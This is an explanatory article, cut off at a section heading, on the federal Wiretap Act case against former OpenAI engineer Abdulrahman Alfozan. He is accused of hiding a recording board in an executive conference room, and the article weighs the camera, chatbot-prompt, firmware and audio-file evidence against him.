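# The criminal case against OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan over a hidden recording device

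## What is Alfozan accused of, and how did the case begin?

Abdulrahman Alfozan is a former engineer at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a hidden device to intercept conversations in one of the company's executive conference rooms. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and the charge became public four days later. He has reportedly pleaded not guilty, and he has not been convicted.

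Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi national. He has been a permanent resident of the United States since September 2020, according to the Reuters report that ran in The Jerusalem Post as *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested after hiding recording device in conference room*. In *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), writing for the Associated Press, report that according to his lawyers' filings he has lived in the US for fifteen years, attended MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, and had a citizenship interview due in November. A LinkedIn profile in his name lists the same two universities and earlier jobs at Meta and Microsoft. Reuters could not verify the profile, and Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, also takes the Meta job from LinkedIn, so the information about these jobs presumably comes from Alfozan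 himself. It fits the prosecutors' description of "a decade of high-tech employment in the Bay Area".

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025, a little over a year before the events in the complaint. Prosecutors call him an engineer, but according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), the company described him as a member of its product team.

Alfozan is charged with one count of "using or endeavoring to use an electronic, mechanical, or other device" in order "to intercept oral communications", according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). "Endeavoring" means trying, so the charge covers an attempt as well as a success. The charge falls under the Wiretap Act, which bans most secret interception of private communications. Under the Act, an oral communication is speech by someone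 who justifiably expects that nobody is intercepting it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine of $250,000 and three years of supervised release.

The October complaint does not charge Alfozan with espionage or stealing trade secrets, though FBI Director Kash Patel spoke of an effort to capture sensitive communications about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology" and the US Attorney in San Francisco called the case a matter of national security. The complaint also gives no detail on what Alfozan might have wanted to do with anything he captured, as Tucker (2026) points out in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*.

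### What a criminal complaint is

A criminal complaint is a sworn statement of a charge. It lets prosecutors open a federal case quickly, before a grand jury has reviewed anything. The complaint against Alfozan is supported by an FBI agent's affidavit, which is a sworn written account of the evidence. The US Department of Justice (2026) has published a complaint from an unrelated April case in the same federal court. That form has spaces for the date, the place, the sections of law and the names of the offences, and it refers to an attached affidavit for the facts. The FBI agent in that case swore to the affidavit by telephone before a magistrate judge, a federal judge who handles early steps such as bail.

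Most of what the public learned in October about the weeks before the arrest comes from that affidavit. In it, the agent had to establish probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that a crime took place and that Alfozan committed it. Courts describe this as a fair probability and have declined to put a number on it. It is much lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard at trial.

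An agent writing an affidavit to establish probable cause can stop once there is enough evidence to show it. *YCS KAM Criminal Complaint* (2018), from an unrelated case about export controls, includes an affidavit "intended to show merely that there is sufficient probable cause", which did not claim to set out everything the agent knew. Agents routinely include a similar statement in affidavits. The FBI may well have had more evidence against Alfozan in October than it disclosed. But an affidavit can include what other people told the agent, the judge normally reads it without hearing from the defence, and no one has been cross-examined. A court can throw out evidence obtained by deliberately misleading the judge, but even an accurate affidavit can be one-sided.

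Prosecutors cannot take a felony case to trial on a complaint alone. They normally need an indictment, which is a formal charge from a grand jury, unless the defendant gives up the right to one. A federal grand jury has between 16 and 23 citizens, who hear the prosecution's evidence in private, with no judge or defence lawyer in the room. At least twelve of them must agree that there is probable cause, the same standard a complaint has to meet, so an indictment is no more a finding of guilt than a complaint is. Prosecutors ordinarily have thirty days from an arrest to get an indictment.

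The law presumes that Alfozan is innocent. The prosecution carries the whole burden of proof, and he does not have to explain anything, including the things in the affidavit that seem to call for an explanation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the prosecutors' announcement, notes that the defence asked the public to withhold judgment. The Justice Department's press office made that harder with a headline that says Alfozan was arrested "for Installing" the device, without "allegedly", although the statements underneath include the word.

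The complaint does not name OpenAI. The agent calls it "Company 1", a common practice when a business is the alleged victim. The company's identity is public anyway, because OpenAI confirmed its part in the case and the Justice Department named the company in its announcement.

### The conference room

The room is in one of OpenAI's San Francisco buildings. Only executives and their assistants could reserve it, according to *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026), the fullest press account of the affidavit. The FBI agent wrote that OpenAI's leaders typically used the room for internal meetings and for "external briefings with government officials and business counterparts".

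The agent also says that people in the room often discussed "highly confidential technical, commercial, and strategic information". The Justice Department lists proprietary research, product plans, commercial relationships, dealings with governments, and nonpublic information about OpenAI's technical progress. All this comes from OpenAI through the FBI, and the company has an interest in stressing how sensitive the room was, but the description is plausible for a room that only executives could book.

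According to the complaint, Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or take part in meetings there. Gioino writes that he "did not have access" to it. But if Alfozan was the man a camera later filmed in the room, he could physically get in, so the restriction was at least partly a matter of permission rather than locks. This weakens the case for OpenAI's security more than it helps Alfozan, because a person with no business in a room needs some other reason for being there.

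### The first device, 28 to 30 September

On Wednesday 30 September, OpenAI staff found a small circuit board, concealed in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of the television in this room. The complaint calls it Recording Device 1. Gioino identifies the model as the XIAO ESP32-S3 Sense, made by the Shenzhen company Seeed. The board is about as big as a thumb, has its own microphone and can save data to a microSD card. It is an ordinary hobbyist's part, and *The Guy Accused of Bugging OpenAI Allegedly Captured Possible Trade Secrets* (Pearl, 2026) gives the price as $14. A television's USB port can usually supply power, so the board may not have needed a battery.

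The complaint dates the installation to "on or about" 28 September, two days before the discovery. That phrase is standard in charging documents and gives prosecutors some room if the date turns out to be slightly wrong. OpenAI determined the date without footage of the installation, because the room had no camera at the time. Cameras elsewhere in the office allegedly recorded Alfozan nearby on that day and on others in September, and the FBI also relies on chatbot records about building such a recorder. None of this evidence directly shows anyone placing the device behind the television.

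The 28 September date also applies only to this board in this spot. In a late November filing that Pearl quotes, prosecutors alleged that Alfozan's personal computer held recordings of OpenAI meetings from "throughout September 2026". If that is right, the recording began before 28 September and had gone on for most of the month by the time of the discovery on the 30th.

### The camera and the 5 October footage

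OpenAI took the matter to the FBI. Neither side has publicly given a precise date for this, but Gioino describes the discovery as the start of cooperation between the company and the bureau. By Monday 5 October there was a camera in the conference room. Tucker reports that OpenAI added it, and ABC News describes it as hidden.

On 5 October this camera filmed a man whom the FBI identifies as Alfozan entering the room. Prosecutors say he "appeared to look behind the television", a phrase repeated in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026). The complaint includes a still from the footage, timestamped 1:20:47 p.m. The Justice Department released the still to the press, and it became the picture that most people associate with the case.

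The image shows Alfozan on camera five days after staff found the device on 30 September, so it cannot show anyone planting it. The room had no camera when the device was put there. The most common misunderstanding of the case is that the image shows the planting, an easy assumption to make because it appeared with *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026).

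Other descriptions of the same few seconds are less wrong but still claim more than the image shows. In the description attached to Forlini's article, the suspect is "checking" the device. The ABC News caption uses the same word, with "allegedly". The caption on Gioino's article has him "attempting to retrieve" it. Both verbs imply that he knew a recorder had been there, which prosecutors have to prove. "Retrieve" is also a guess about what he meant to do next. Reuters was more exact. Its caption in The Jerusalem Post describes a man looking behind a television where a device "had been placed". In November, Pearl reported that the hidden board allegedly recorded its own video, including footage of Alfozan peering around the television to inspect it. If this refers to 5 October, it mixes up two cameras, since the still in the complaint came from the one OpenAI had put in the room.

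The footage's strength as evidence depends partly on facts missing from the October accounts. On the prosecution's reading, a man with no authority to be in the conference room went in and looked behind the television, where people rarely look and where a recorder had been hidden. An innocent explanation would have to cover both the entry and the looking. Perhaps the screen was not working, or he had heard about the discovery and was curious. Curiosity would be hard to sustain as an explanation if OpenAI had kept the discovery quiet, as it had good reason to do while setting up a hidden camera, but it is unclear from the early reporting who among the staff knew. It is also unclear whether anything was still in the USB port that afternoon, or whether he reached for it.

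### The bag in the printer room

According to the complaint, Alfozan left a bag unattended in a printer room the same day. OpenAI's security staff searched it and found his wallet, identification, and a second Seeed recording board similar to the one from behind the television. They removed the board.

Alfozan told the company that he had lost the bag. He collected it from the lost and found around noon on 6 October and afterwards sent a written update about items he described as stolen. According to Gioino's account of the court documents, he listed one credit card, about $500 in cash, two AirPods, a headphone, a pair of sunglasses and a power bank, but not the board.

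Prosecutors want the omission to suggest that Alfozan knew what the circuit board was for. Someone who owned the board for innocent reasons would probably mention losing it if he was already listing missing sunglasses, while someone who knew its purpose would have a strong reason to keep quiet. This is a fair point and would probably persuade a jury, but it is not strong evidence on its own. The board cost about as much as a cheap lunch for two, and a person may simply not think of it or notice that it has gone. According to Gioino, security removed the second device, but that account does not explain what happened to the cash or the credit card on the list. If those items did go missing, somebody else may have been in the bag, and a defence lawyer would want to know who and when. If they did not, the message is much worse for Alfozan, because it would look like an attempt to find out what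 security had seen without asking.

The second device matters more than the list because it was next to Alfozan's wallet and ID, while the first was in a room that many people used and its position didn't point to any one person. Owning such a board is legal, and engineers buy them for many kinds of projects, so the second device's importance depends on how similar it was to the first. Reuters describes the one in the bag as a "similar customized device". If the customisation matches, that would be much stronger evidence than two copies of the same cheap part.

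Accounts differ on who opened the bag. Reuters attributes the find to "investigators", while the Associated Press and Gioino attribute it to OpenAI's own people. The difference could matter legally because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and by private parties acting on its behalf, but not searches a company makes for its own purposes. OpenAI and the FBI were already in touch by 5 October. If the FBI asked for the search, the defence would have an argument against it. That argument would be much weaker if security staff opened an unattended bag on their own initiative after a bug had just been found in the office.

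It is also unclear from the early accounts whether security already suspected Alfozan. OpenAI said publicly that it had used its own AI models to work out what the device was and where it came from, and in this way identified "a specific employee" who had planted it a few days earlier. The statement then mentions the referral to the FBI, which suggests that OpenAI had a name before it called the bureau, though the statement may not follow the order of events. If OpenAI did have a name, the camera and the bag confirmed an existing suspicion. The order matters because a match found in a stranger's bag is stronger evidence than one found by searching someone already under suspicion, though both are strong.

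Up to this point, OpenAI had handled nearly all the physical evidence. Its staff found the first device behind a television and estimated when it had been installed. The company's cameras covered the office, and its staff added the one in the conference room. Its security team opened the bag and removed the second board. There was nothing improper in this, but the prosecution will depend on OpenAI employees as witnesses and on whether they kept good records of who handled what.

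### Arrest and first court appearance

Agents arrested Alfozan on Friday 9 October, nine days after the discovery and three days before his booked flight to Saudi Arabia. OpenAI's public statement on the case confirms that the company fired him but does not say when. The exchange about the bag suggests that he was still an employee on 6 October, so the firing probably came within a day or two of the arrest.

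Early accounts of the case give dates for the arrest and the unsealing of the complaint, but not for its filing. The agent must have finished the affidavit after midday on 6 October, because it covers Alfozan's collection of the bag at that time and the message that followed. The complaint was public by 13 October. Usually a judge approves a complaint and issues an arrest warrant based on it, which would put the filing between 6 and 9 October. But agents can arrest someone without a warrant if they have probable cause and bring the complaint to a judge promptly afterwards, so it may have been filed after the arrest.

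The document stayed under seal, meaning closed to the public, until Tuesday 13 October. Courts often seal a complaint until the arrest so that the suspect does not learn of it and flee. The document probably stayed sealed for a few days after the arrest because the arrest was on a Friday and the following Monday was Columbus Day, a federal holiday, which made Tuesday the next regular court day.

Alfozan appeared that day in federal court in San Francisco. He did not enter a plea, which is normal at a first appearance on a complaint. At that stage, the judge mainly tells the defendant the charge, explains his rights, and addresses legal representation and custody. Reporters could not immediately establish who was representing him. The court set the next hearing for 19 October.

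## What evidence ties Alfozan to the device?

No public account of the case mentions a fingerprint, a DNA match, an eyewitness or a confession. The evidence that Alfozan built the first device and hid it is circumstantial, so a jury would have to infer those acts from other facts. Federal judges in California routinely tell juries that circumstantial evidence can carry as much weight as direct evidence. Because this evidence depends on inference, each item needs to be checked for innocent explanations, first on its own and then together with the others.

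OpenAI's security team found the board in a routine sweep, according to Forlini (2026), in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*. The discovery therefore did not depend on anyone suspecting Alfozan, and the company and the FBI then had to trace the anonymous board to a person.

### The office cameras

Gioino reports, citing the affidavit, that cameras inside OpenAI's offices recorded Alfozan near the executive conference room on ten different days in September. He was there from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. on Monday 28 September, the day OpenAI believes someone installed the device. The room itself had no camera yet.

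The footage is evidence of opportunity because it shows Alfozan close to the room on the relevant day, so he could not easily claim to have been elsewhere. How much more it proves depends on where he normally worked. He was near the room on about half of the 21 working days in September 2026. That would be unremarkable, perhaps even a little low, if his desk was down the corridor, but ten trips to the area around a room he had no authority to enter would be hard to explain if he worked on another floor or in another building. The early accounts don't give the location of his desk or the number of other employees the cameras recorded there just as often, a comparison a defence lawyer would ask for first.

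The four-hour period on 28 September is also ambiguous. Pushing a thumb-sized board into the back of a television takes a minute or two, so a long stay nearby could mean that he was waiting for the room to empty or just working an ordinary afternoon. The start and end times may also be the first and last sightings of the day, with gaps in between.

A camera facing the door would have been far more useful, because it could have shown everyone who entered between 28 and 30 September. The US Department of Justice wrote only that Alfozan "appeared near" the room before the discovery. The FBI presumably had no footage in October of him entering on the 28th, because an agent would probably have included it in the affidavit. The footage of him inside the room is from 5 October.

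### Questions to the productivity agent

OpenAI employees can ask an internal AI assistant, the productivity agent, about such things as buildings and calendars. Alfozan allegedly asked it about building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities, calendars, and the locations of "leadership and exec" meetings and meetings with outside partners. According to Gioino, Alfozan also asked which rooms held six or more people. Bot Mutiny, citing the BBC's account of the complaint, dates the questions from 17 August to 16 September, between six weeks and twelve days before the alleged installation.

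One of the quoted questions was "can you list today's meeting in this room". Another asked where external partners would usually meet with OpenAI.

There is probably little dispute about who asked the assistant these questions. It is a company tool, presumably behind an employee login, and prosecutors attribute the questions directly to Alfozan. Their purpose is less clear. A member of a product team may well need a room for eight people or want to know where to bring a visitor, and companies install these assistants for tasks like looking up calendars. The questions about leadership meetings are harder to explain as room booking, since someone with no authority to use the executives' room had no need to know when they were in it. But an employee might also ask such questions out of curiosity, or in the hope of catching an executive between meetings.

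A heavy user can ask an assistant hundreds of questions in a month, and the agent writing the affidavit was free to pick the dozen that looked bad. The full log would show whether the questions about rooms stood out from the rest or came up during a routine exchange about scheduling a partner visit.

It would also show the answers. If the assistant named the room where the device was later found, the questions are tied to the crime scene. If it named other rooms or declined to answer, the questions are evidence of little more than general curiosity about executives' meetings. Gioino writes that Alfozan chose this room because confidential discussions were held there, but the Justice Department uses nearly the same words only to describe the room. That passage is probably the FBI agent's explanation of why the room was sensitive, not evidence of what Alfozan was thinking. *Fortune*, which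 published Gioino's article, asked OpenAI whether the questions had set off any alert before the device was discovered, but had received no reply by publication.

### The chatbot prompts

According to the affidavit, someone using a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife asked for help between 24 and 30 September with building what one prompt called "a continuous audio recorder". The complaint does not charge her.

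The user wanted to listen live over a wireless connection and encrypt the memory card, according to the Justice Department passage quoted by Pearl (2026) in *The ‘Sophisticated’ Bug OpenAI Found in Its Conference Room Can Be Yours*. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* also reports a prompt about decrypting recordings after removing the card. In other prompts, according to Gioino, the user asked for "a second unit" that would start recording when someone spoke, and then for "a third unit". Public descriptions of the case mention only two boards, and it is unknown whether anyone built a third.

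Recording sound at home can be innocent. People build baby monitors and birdsong recorders from boards like this one, and the couple had recently had a baby, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The defence has not publicly offered this explanation. It would explain live listening and recording triggered by sound, but it does not easily explain encrypting the card, and still less what the Justice Department calls "obfuscating" the device, which means disguising what it is or does.

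The prompts from 27 and 28 September matter more than any of these requests. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Justice Department's announcement, the same account submitted prompts on those dates about the very device that OpenAI later found, including its custom header and unique MAC address. A MAC address is a 48-bit number that a manufacturer gives to a piece of networking hardware. Typically the first half identifies the manufacturer and the second half, which has about 16.8 million possible values, identifies the individual unit, so even two boards of the same model that look identical should have different MAC addresses.

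If the match is right, the account's user was dealing with this particular board two or three days before anybody at OpenAI knew it existed, so the address could not have come from office gossip or a news report. The user could have shared the address without being obviously careless, because people who ask a chatbot for help with hardware often paste in the board's output, which can include the address.

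Some questions remain. Software can change the MAC address a device reports, although it is hard to see why anyone would have copied this one. "Custom header" could mean either a distinctive opening to the device's files or a row of pins on its board, and the two would differ a good deal as evidence. The Justice Department also describes these prompts without quoting them, so the public has only its statement that the addresses match. But prosecutors probably got this right, because the match is easy to check.

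### Who typed the prompts?

The prompts came from an account linked to Alfozan's wife, so prosecutors need further evidence to attribute them to him. The Justice Department says her account "shared multiple identifiers and attributes" with his chatbot account. Gioino describes a reference to Alfozan's personal account, as well as shared unique identifiers and IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

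The shared IP addresses prove little because an IP address identifies a connection, not a person. Everyone on a home network usually shares one public address, so a married couple's accounts would have addresses in common even if neither spouse ever used the other's account.

The other identifiers' value as evidence depends on what they are, and the early accounts leave that out. A shared payment card would show only who pays the bills. A shared code identifying a particular browser or computer would show that someone had used both accounts on the same machine. That would be stronger evidence, particularly if Alfozan carried the machine to work, but it still would not show who was using it at a given moment, because couples sometimes share laptops.

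Much of the case that Alfozan wrote the prompts rests on their content. The account's user knew the board's MAC address, and the board ended up in Alfozan's workplace. Even if his wife had typed the prompts for her own purposes, someone would still have had to take the board into OpenAI's building and hide it in an executive conference room, and Alfozan was the one in the household who worked there. Forlini reports that he studied computer science at MIT, so he also had the right background.

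This reasoning is sound, but it relies on the device's location to show that Alfozan typed the prompts, and prosecutors then want to use the prompts to show that he put the device there. A jury can reason this way as long as it does not count the same fact twice.

Prosecutors interpret the use of his wife's account as concealment. Someone planning to bug his employer would have reason to avoid his own account, especially if the employer owned the chatbot. Forlini identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT, but the Justice Department has not named it and Gioino calls it unknown. The innocent explanation is that the couple shared a subscription, or that her account happened to be open on the computer. Knowing how often he used the account for ordinary questions before 24 September would help to decide between these explanations.

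Comparing times on 28 September could largely settle who typed the prompts. The account was active that day, and the cameras recorded Alfozan near the conference room for much of the afternoon. If prompts came from the office network during those hours, that would suggest he was typing. Somebody else probably was if they came from the couple's home while he was on camera at work. Prosecutors should have the records needed for this comparison, but none of the October reporting gives the hours.

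His wife could answer the question directly, but a federal court generally cannot make someone testify against their spouse in a criminal trial. She also left the US soon after the arrest, according to 凤凰网. Alfozan's lawyers have said that she left because of a visa problem and planned to return. Without her, prosecutors would have to rely on the records. To show the prompts to a jury as Alfozan's, they would need enough evidence for a reasonable juror to conclude that he wrote them. That standard is low, and the jury could still decide that he did not.

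### The board and its firmware

Seeed Studio makes the board, lists its size as 21 by 17.8 millimetres, and sells the series to developers. OpenAI called the device a "sophisticated recording device", which Pearl mocked because anyone can buy the board online. Both views are fair, since any sophistication was in the software someone had written for the board.

The board is an ordinary hobbyist's part, so it has far more possible buyers for the FBI to investigate than a rare piece of surveillance equipment would. No early account mentions a receipt or an order in Alfozan's name, although an online purchase usually leaves such a record.

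According to Gioino, the firmware on the first device, which is the program stored on it, had a compilation date of 28 September. Compiling translates the code a person writes into a form the chip can run, and programming tools often stamp the result with the date and time on the computer that did the work.

Someone finished the device's firmware on 28 September, and OpenAI found the board behind the television on the 30th. If the firmware was loaded before the board was hidden, someone put the board there within a period of less than three days, which includes Alfozan's afternoon near the room. The 28th also falls within the week of the chatbot prompts, so the account's user was asking for help with a recorder on the same day the firmware was finished.

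The firmware date could be wrong if the clock on the computer that produced it was wrong. If the owner could update the board over a wireless connection, which some boards of this kind allow, the device might have been behind the television for longer and received a new program on the 28th. OpenAI has not explained how it arrived at an installation date of "on or about" 28 September. If it took that date from the firmware, the installation date is not independent evidence, and the device could equally have been installed on the 29th. The accounts of the affidavit give no times for Alfozan's movements that day.

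The hour when the program was compiled would also help test the prosecution's account. A 2 p.m. timestamp would be consistent with Alfozan's presence until 6:30 p.m., but a 9 p.m. timestamp would mean he could not have planted the board with that program during those hours, and prosecutors would need a later visit or a remote update to explain it.

If the government's later claim about audio files from throughout September is right, the prompts and the firmware cannot be the whole history. Recordings from early in the month would mean a recorder existed before the first reported prompt on September 24. The first device might then be a replacement or an improved version, which would fit the requests to "improve" the audio. Prosecutors have not publicly described such a sequence.

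### Two similar boards

The board in Alfozan's bag is stronger evidence the more closely it matches the first device. Suppose that one in 200 employees at a technology company carries this model of board around. In a company of 5,000 people, that is 25 employees, and at least 24 of them would be innocent if the culprit worked alone. Finding the board in one employee's bag would therefore not be enough to show that this employee planted the device.

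If the two boards run the same custom program, the obvious explanation would be that one person made both or that the makers knew each other, since hardly any of the 25 would have that program. Reuters describes the second board as "customized", which is some evidence of a shared program, but does not say whether the customisation was in the software, in the hardware, or in something as minor as an attached antenna. A forensic comparison could show whether the programs match, and the FBI has presumably done one.

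The prompts also link the board found in the bag to the rest of the prosecution's case, because the account's user had asked for a second unit a few days before that board turned up. The value of this link again depends on whether Alfozan typed the prompts, or at least knew about them.

### How the evidence combines

The cameras, the assistant's logs, the chatbot account and the two boards are separate sources, so a mistake in one would not account for the others. A mislabelled camera would not explain a MAC address in a chatbot conversation, and the circuit board in a bag would still need explaining if a prompt had been attributed to the wrong person. Even fairly weak pieces of independent evidence add up quickly, because it would take several separate coincidences for all of them to implicate an innocent person.

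The pieces of evidence are less independent than they look. The footage near the room and the questions to the productivity agent would both be much weaker evidence if Alfozan's job gave him ordinary reasons to be in that part of the building and to deal with outside partners. All the chatbot evidence, from encryption to the MAC address to the second unit, depends on the assumption that he was the person using one account. If someone else typed the incriminating prompts, it doesn't matter how many there are.

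The assistant's logs and the physical evidence both came from OpenAI, and if the chatbot was ChatGPT, OpenAI's servers also held the prompts. OpenAI told Pearl that the AI analysis that led it to its suspect drew on forensic images of the device's storage. If the account was a ChatGPT account, OpenAI could plausibly have taken a shortcut by searching its records for the board's MAC address and finding the prompts directly, though it has not described doing so. A single match, to an employee's household, would be very strong evidence, but it would also make the accuracy of OpenAI's records central to the trial.

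An innocent explanation for all the evidence is hard to find. A colleague who wanted to frame Alfozan could have hidden the first board and slipped the second into his unattended bag, but would also have needed access to his wife's chatbot account for a week. Someone at home could have used the account and put a board in his bag, but could not easily have got into the conference room. Alfozan might have built the boards as a hobby, and a colleague might have got hold of one and hidden it. That would explain most of the evidence, but the colleague would have had to act within about three days of the firmware's completion, and Alfozan would have had to look behind the right television on 5 October by coincidence.

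The evidence is stronger on who made the device than on who hid it. The MAC address ties the board to the household, and Alfozan's job at OpenAI and the board in his bag tie the household's project to him. To show that he hid the device, prosecutors have only that he was nearby and that there is no other obvious candidate. That is well above probable cause. At trial they would need stronger evidence, especially of who wrote the prompts, since so much else depends on that.

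### The defence's first response

Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character". He told Forlini that his information was still limited and that he would respond more fully in court. He said Alfozan was proud to work at OpenAI and was surprised by the search and arrest. OpenAI fired Alfozan that same day, 9 October. The headline of Combs (2026), *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, quotes another of Pernik's remarks.

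None of this addresses the cameras, the prompts or the boards, but Pernik was speaking a day after the complaint became public, before he could have examined the evidence. A lawyer who commits a client to a detailed story that early may regret it. In his statement to the BBC, which Bot Mutiny quotes, he promised to investigate "what actually happened, who was responsible and any possible reasons why". That leaves room to argue that someone else hid the device, or that Alfozan hid it for a less serious reason than the government suggests.

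A defendant in a federal trial may call witnesses to say that he is honest and law-abiding, and a jury may treat their testimony as a reason to doubt his guilt. But prosecutors can then challenge those witnesses and bring their own evidence about his character. Such testimony tends to help most when a case is one person's word against another's, and the case against Alfozan depends mainly on records.

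Pernik also asked the public not to draw conclusions from his client's national origin, which is fair when judging who built and hid the device. The evidence on whether Alfozan typed the prompts or went into the room would be just as strong if he were American rather than Saudi.

On 6 November a different lawyer for Alfozan, David Rizk, told the court that his client was not guilty of the single charge, according to 凤凰网. The arguments reported later that month were mostly about motive. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a motion in which Rizk wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence to support the theory that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets. Rizk was seeking his client's release at the time, so he had little reason to offer another explanation for the MAC address or the second board.

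## Were any OpenAI conversations recorded?

If prosecutors have described their evidence accurately, dozens of OpenAI conversations were recorded. The recordings they describe are audio files from Alfozan's personal computer, which they first made public in November. As far as the public knows, nobody has read the memory card from the recorder behind the television. Nobody has claimed that OpenAI pulled a device full of recorded executive meetings out of the wall, though press reports often give that impression by confusing the computer files with the memory card.

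### The memory card

The first device stored its data on a microSD card, and OpenAI made an exact forensic copy of the card. According to Gioino, the FBI agent wrote that "none of the files on it could be recovered or decrypted", so in October it was unknown whether the device had recorded any conversations.

OpenAI and the Justice Department both said publicly that the contents were encrypted, but the agent wrote in the affidavit only that they "may have been". Bot Mutiny notes that the Justice Department credited this finding to OpenAI, so the two public statements probably aren't independent. The agent was writing under oath, which may explain the more careful wording.

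Encryption is the likeliest explanation for the unreadable card, because the user of the chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife had asked how to encrypt it. Another possibility is that the files were damaged. This can happen when a recorder loses power while writing, and OpenAI's staff presumably cut the power when they unplugged the board. Home-made software can also save data in a format that ordinary tools don't recognise.

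An unreadable card cannot prove that the device recorded anyone, or that it failed. Without the key, no one can distinguish an encrypted recording of a leadership meeting from one of an empty room. If the encryption was deliberate, it is evidence about intention, because people don't usually encrypt recordings they are happy for others to hear.

The amount of data on the card would give a little more evidence of how much the device recorded. The agent's reference to "files" suggests that OpenAI could see that the card held some. One of the prompts quoted by The Jerusalem Post was about saving "compressed WAV recordings to an SD card". An hour of sound takes up about 29 megabytes at a common quality for speech (16,000 samples a second, compressed to a quarter of their size). A gigabyte would therefore hold about 35 hours, which is most of the time the device is supposed to have spent behind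 the television. An almost empty card would suggest that the device barely worked. No report gives the amount of data, and even a full card would show only that the microphone was on.

Someone may still decrypt the card. The account's user also asked how to "decrypt and recover recordings from the removed card", which suggests a plan to read it on another machine. If that machine was Alfozan's computer, the FBI might find the key or a decryption program there. Pearl's report of video from the hidden board would mean that somebody has already read at least one file from it. But the report conflicts with the affidavit, and the video probably came from OpenAI's own camera. Prosecutors could bring the charge without the card's contents because the charge covers an attempt.

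### The audio files on the computer

On Monday 23 November, prosecutors argued in a court filing against releasing Alfozan before trial. They wrote that his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including "dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations that occurred at OpenAI", according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026).

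That leaves many files unexplained. Some may have nothing to do with OpenAI. Others could be fragments of the same meetings, since a voice-activated recorder may start a new file after every long silence. The prosecutors' count of "dozens" is the relevant one, but it is unclear whether they had listened to everything by then.

The most detailed account of the files comes from the Indian newspaper Jagran (2026), in a Hindi summary of a New York Times report. It describes 15 folders arranged by date, with recordings from 8 to 28 September. On 12 days, the recordings included meetings in the executive conference room.

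The period from 8 to 28 September, starting on the Tuesday after Labor Day, had exactly 15 working days. If each folder holds one day, somebody recorded at OpenAI on every working day for three weeks, which would be hard to explain as a phone left running by accident. The dates also cover less of the month than the prosecutors' phrase "throughout September" suggests, since nothing in this account dates from the first week or from after the 28th.

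The only public description of these files comes from prosecutors, who wrote it to keep Alfozan in jail. No report mentions anyone playing the audio in open court, and the defence has not yet had a chance to test it at trial. But the claim is easy to check, because people at OpenAI would recognise their own voices and could match a conversation to a calendar entry. Prosecutors would be taking a foolish risk if they had invented or badly exaggerated it. The recordings therefore probably exist, though it is much less clear how they were made.

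### What made the recordings?

The first device could have made very few of these recordings, at least in the form OpenAI found it. OpenAI dates its installation to about 28 September, the last day covered by the folders and the day someone finished the device's firmware. Anything it picked up on the 29th or 30th would be on the unreadable card, so the 28th is probably the only date that the card and the computer could have in common. Decrypting the card might add two days of recordings, but it would not reproduce the files on the computer.

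None of the reports identifies the equipment that made the earlier recordings. There are a few possibilities:

- An earlier recorder was in the conference room for most of September, and on the 28th someone replaced it, or took it out, reprogrammed it and put it back. This would explain why the folders stop on that date, because nobody collected the recordings made afterwards.
- The second device, the board from Alfozan's bag, made some of them before 5 October.
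- Alfozan, or someone else, used a phone or a laptop. This would be easy in a meeting he attended and much harder in a room where he had no business.

The first explanation seems the most natural for the 12 days in the executive conference room, but it leaves open why OpenAI's security sweeps didn't find a recorder there sooner. That depends on how often the company carried them out. Jagran does not say where the recordings from the other three days came from. The Associated Press, as relayed by Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news digest, reported that OpenAI has evidence Alfozan planned to place more devices in its offices, but no report mentions anyone installing a recorder in another room.

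Cameras recorded Alfozan near the conference room on ten days in September, and there are recordings from inside the room on twelve days. These counts don't conflict, because a hidden recorder can run without its owner nearby. If prosecutors published both lists of dates, readers could check whether he visited when someone would have needed to collect a card or fix a fault.

According to Gioino, the prompts included requests for "downloading/deleting recordings" and for a "power-only" USB connection, which would have kept the television from detecting a storage device. A board set up like that could send its audio files to the computer wirelessly, or someone could take out the card. Wireless downloading might explain a long afternoon spent near the room without going in. But these prompts date from 24 September onwards, more than two weeks after the first recordings, so an earlier recorder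 may not have had the same features.

Jagran also reports that, according to court documents, Alfozan used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, through his wife's account to build the recorder and add a voice-detection feature. If so, OpenAI probably had its own records of the prompts.

A forensic examiner could connect the files to a particular recorder, or rule it out. Audio files carry technical details such as the sampling rate and compression method, and the Justice Department has mentioned a "custom header" in the prompts about the first device. If the header is a distinctive sequence at the start of that device's files, finding it in the files on the computer would be strong evidence of a common origin, though converting them to an ordinary format would remove it. The sound might also help, since a microphone wrapped in toilet paper behind a television should sound different from a phone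 on a table.

### Whose meetings were they?

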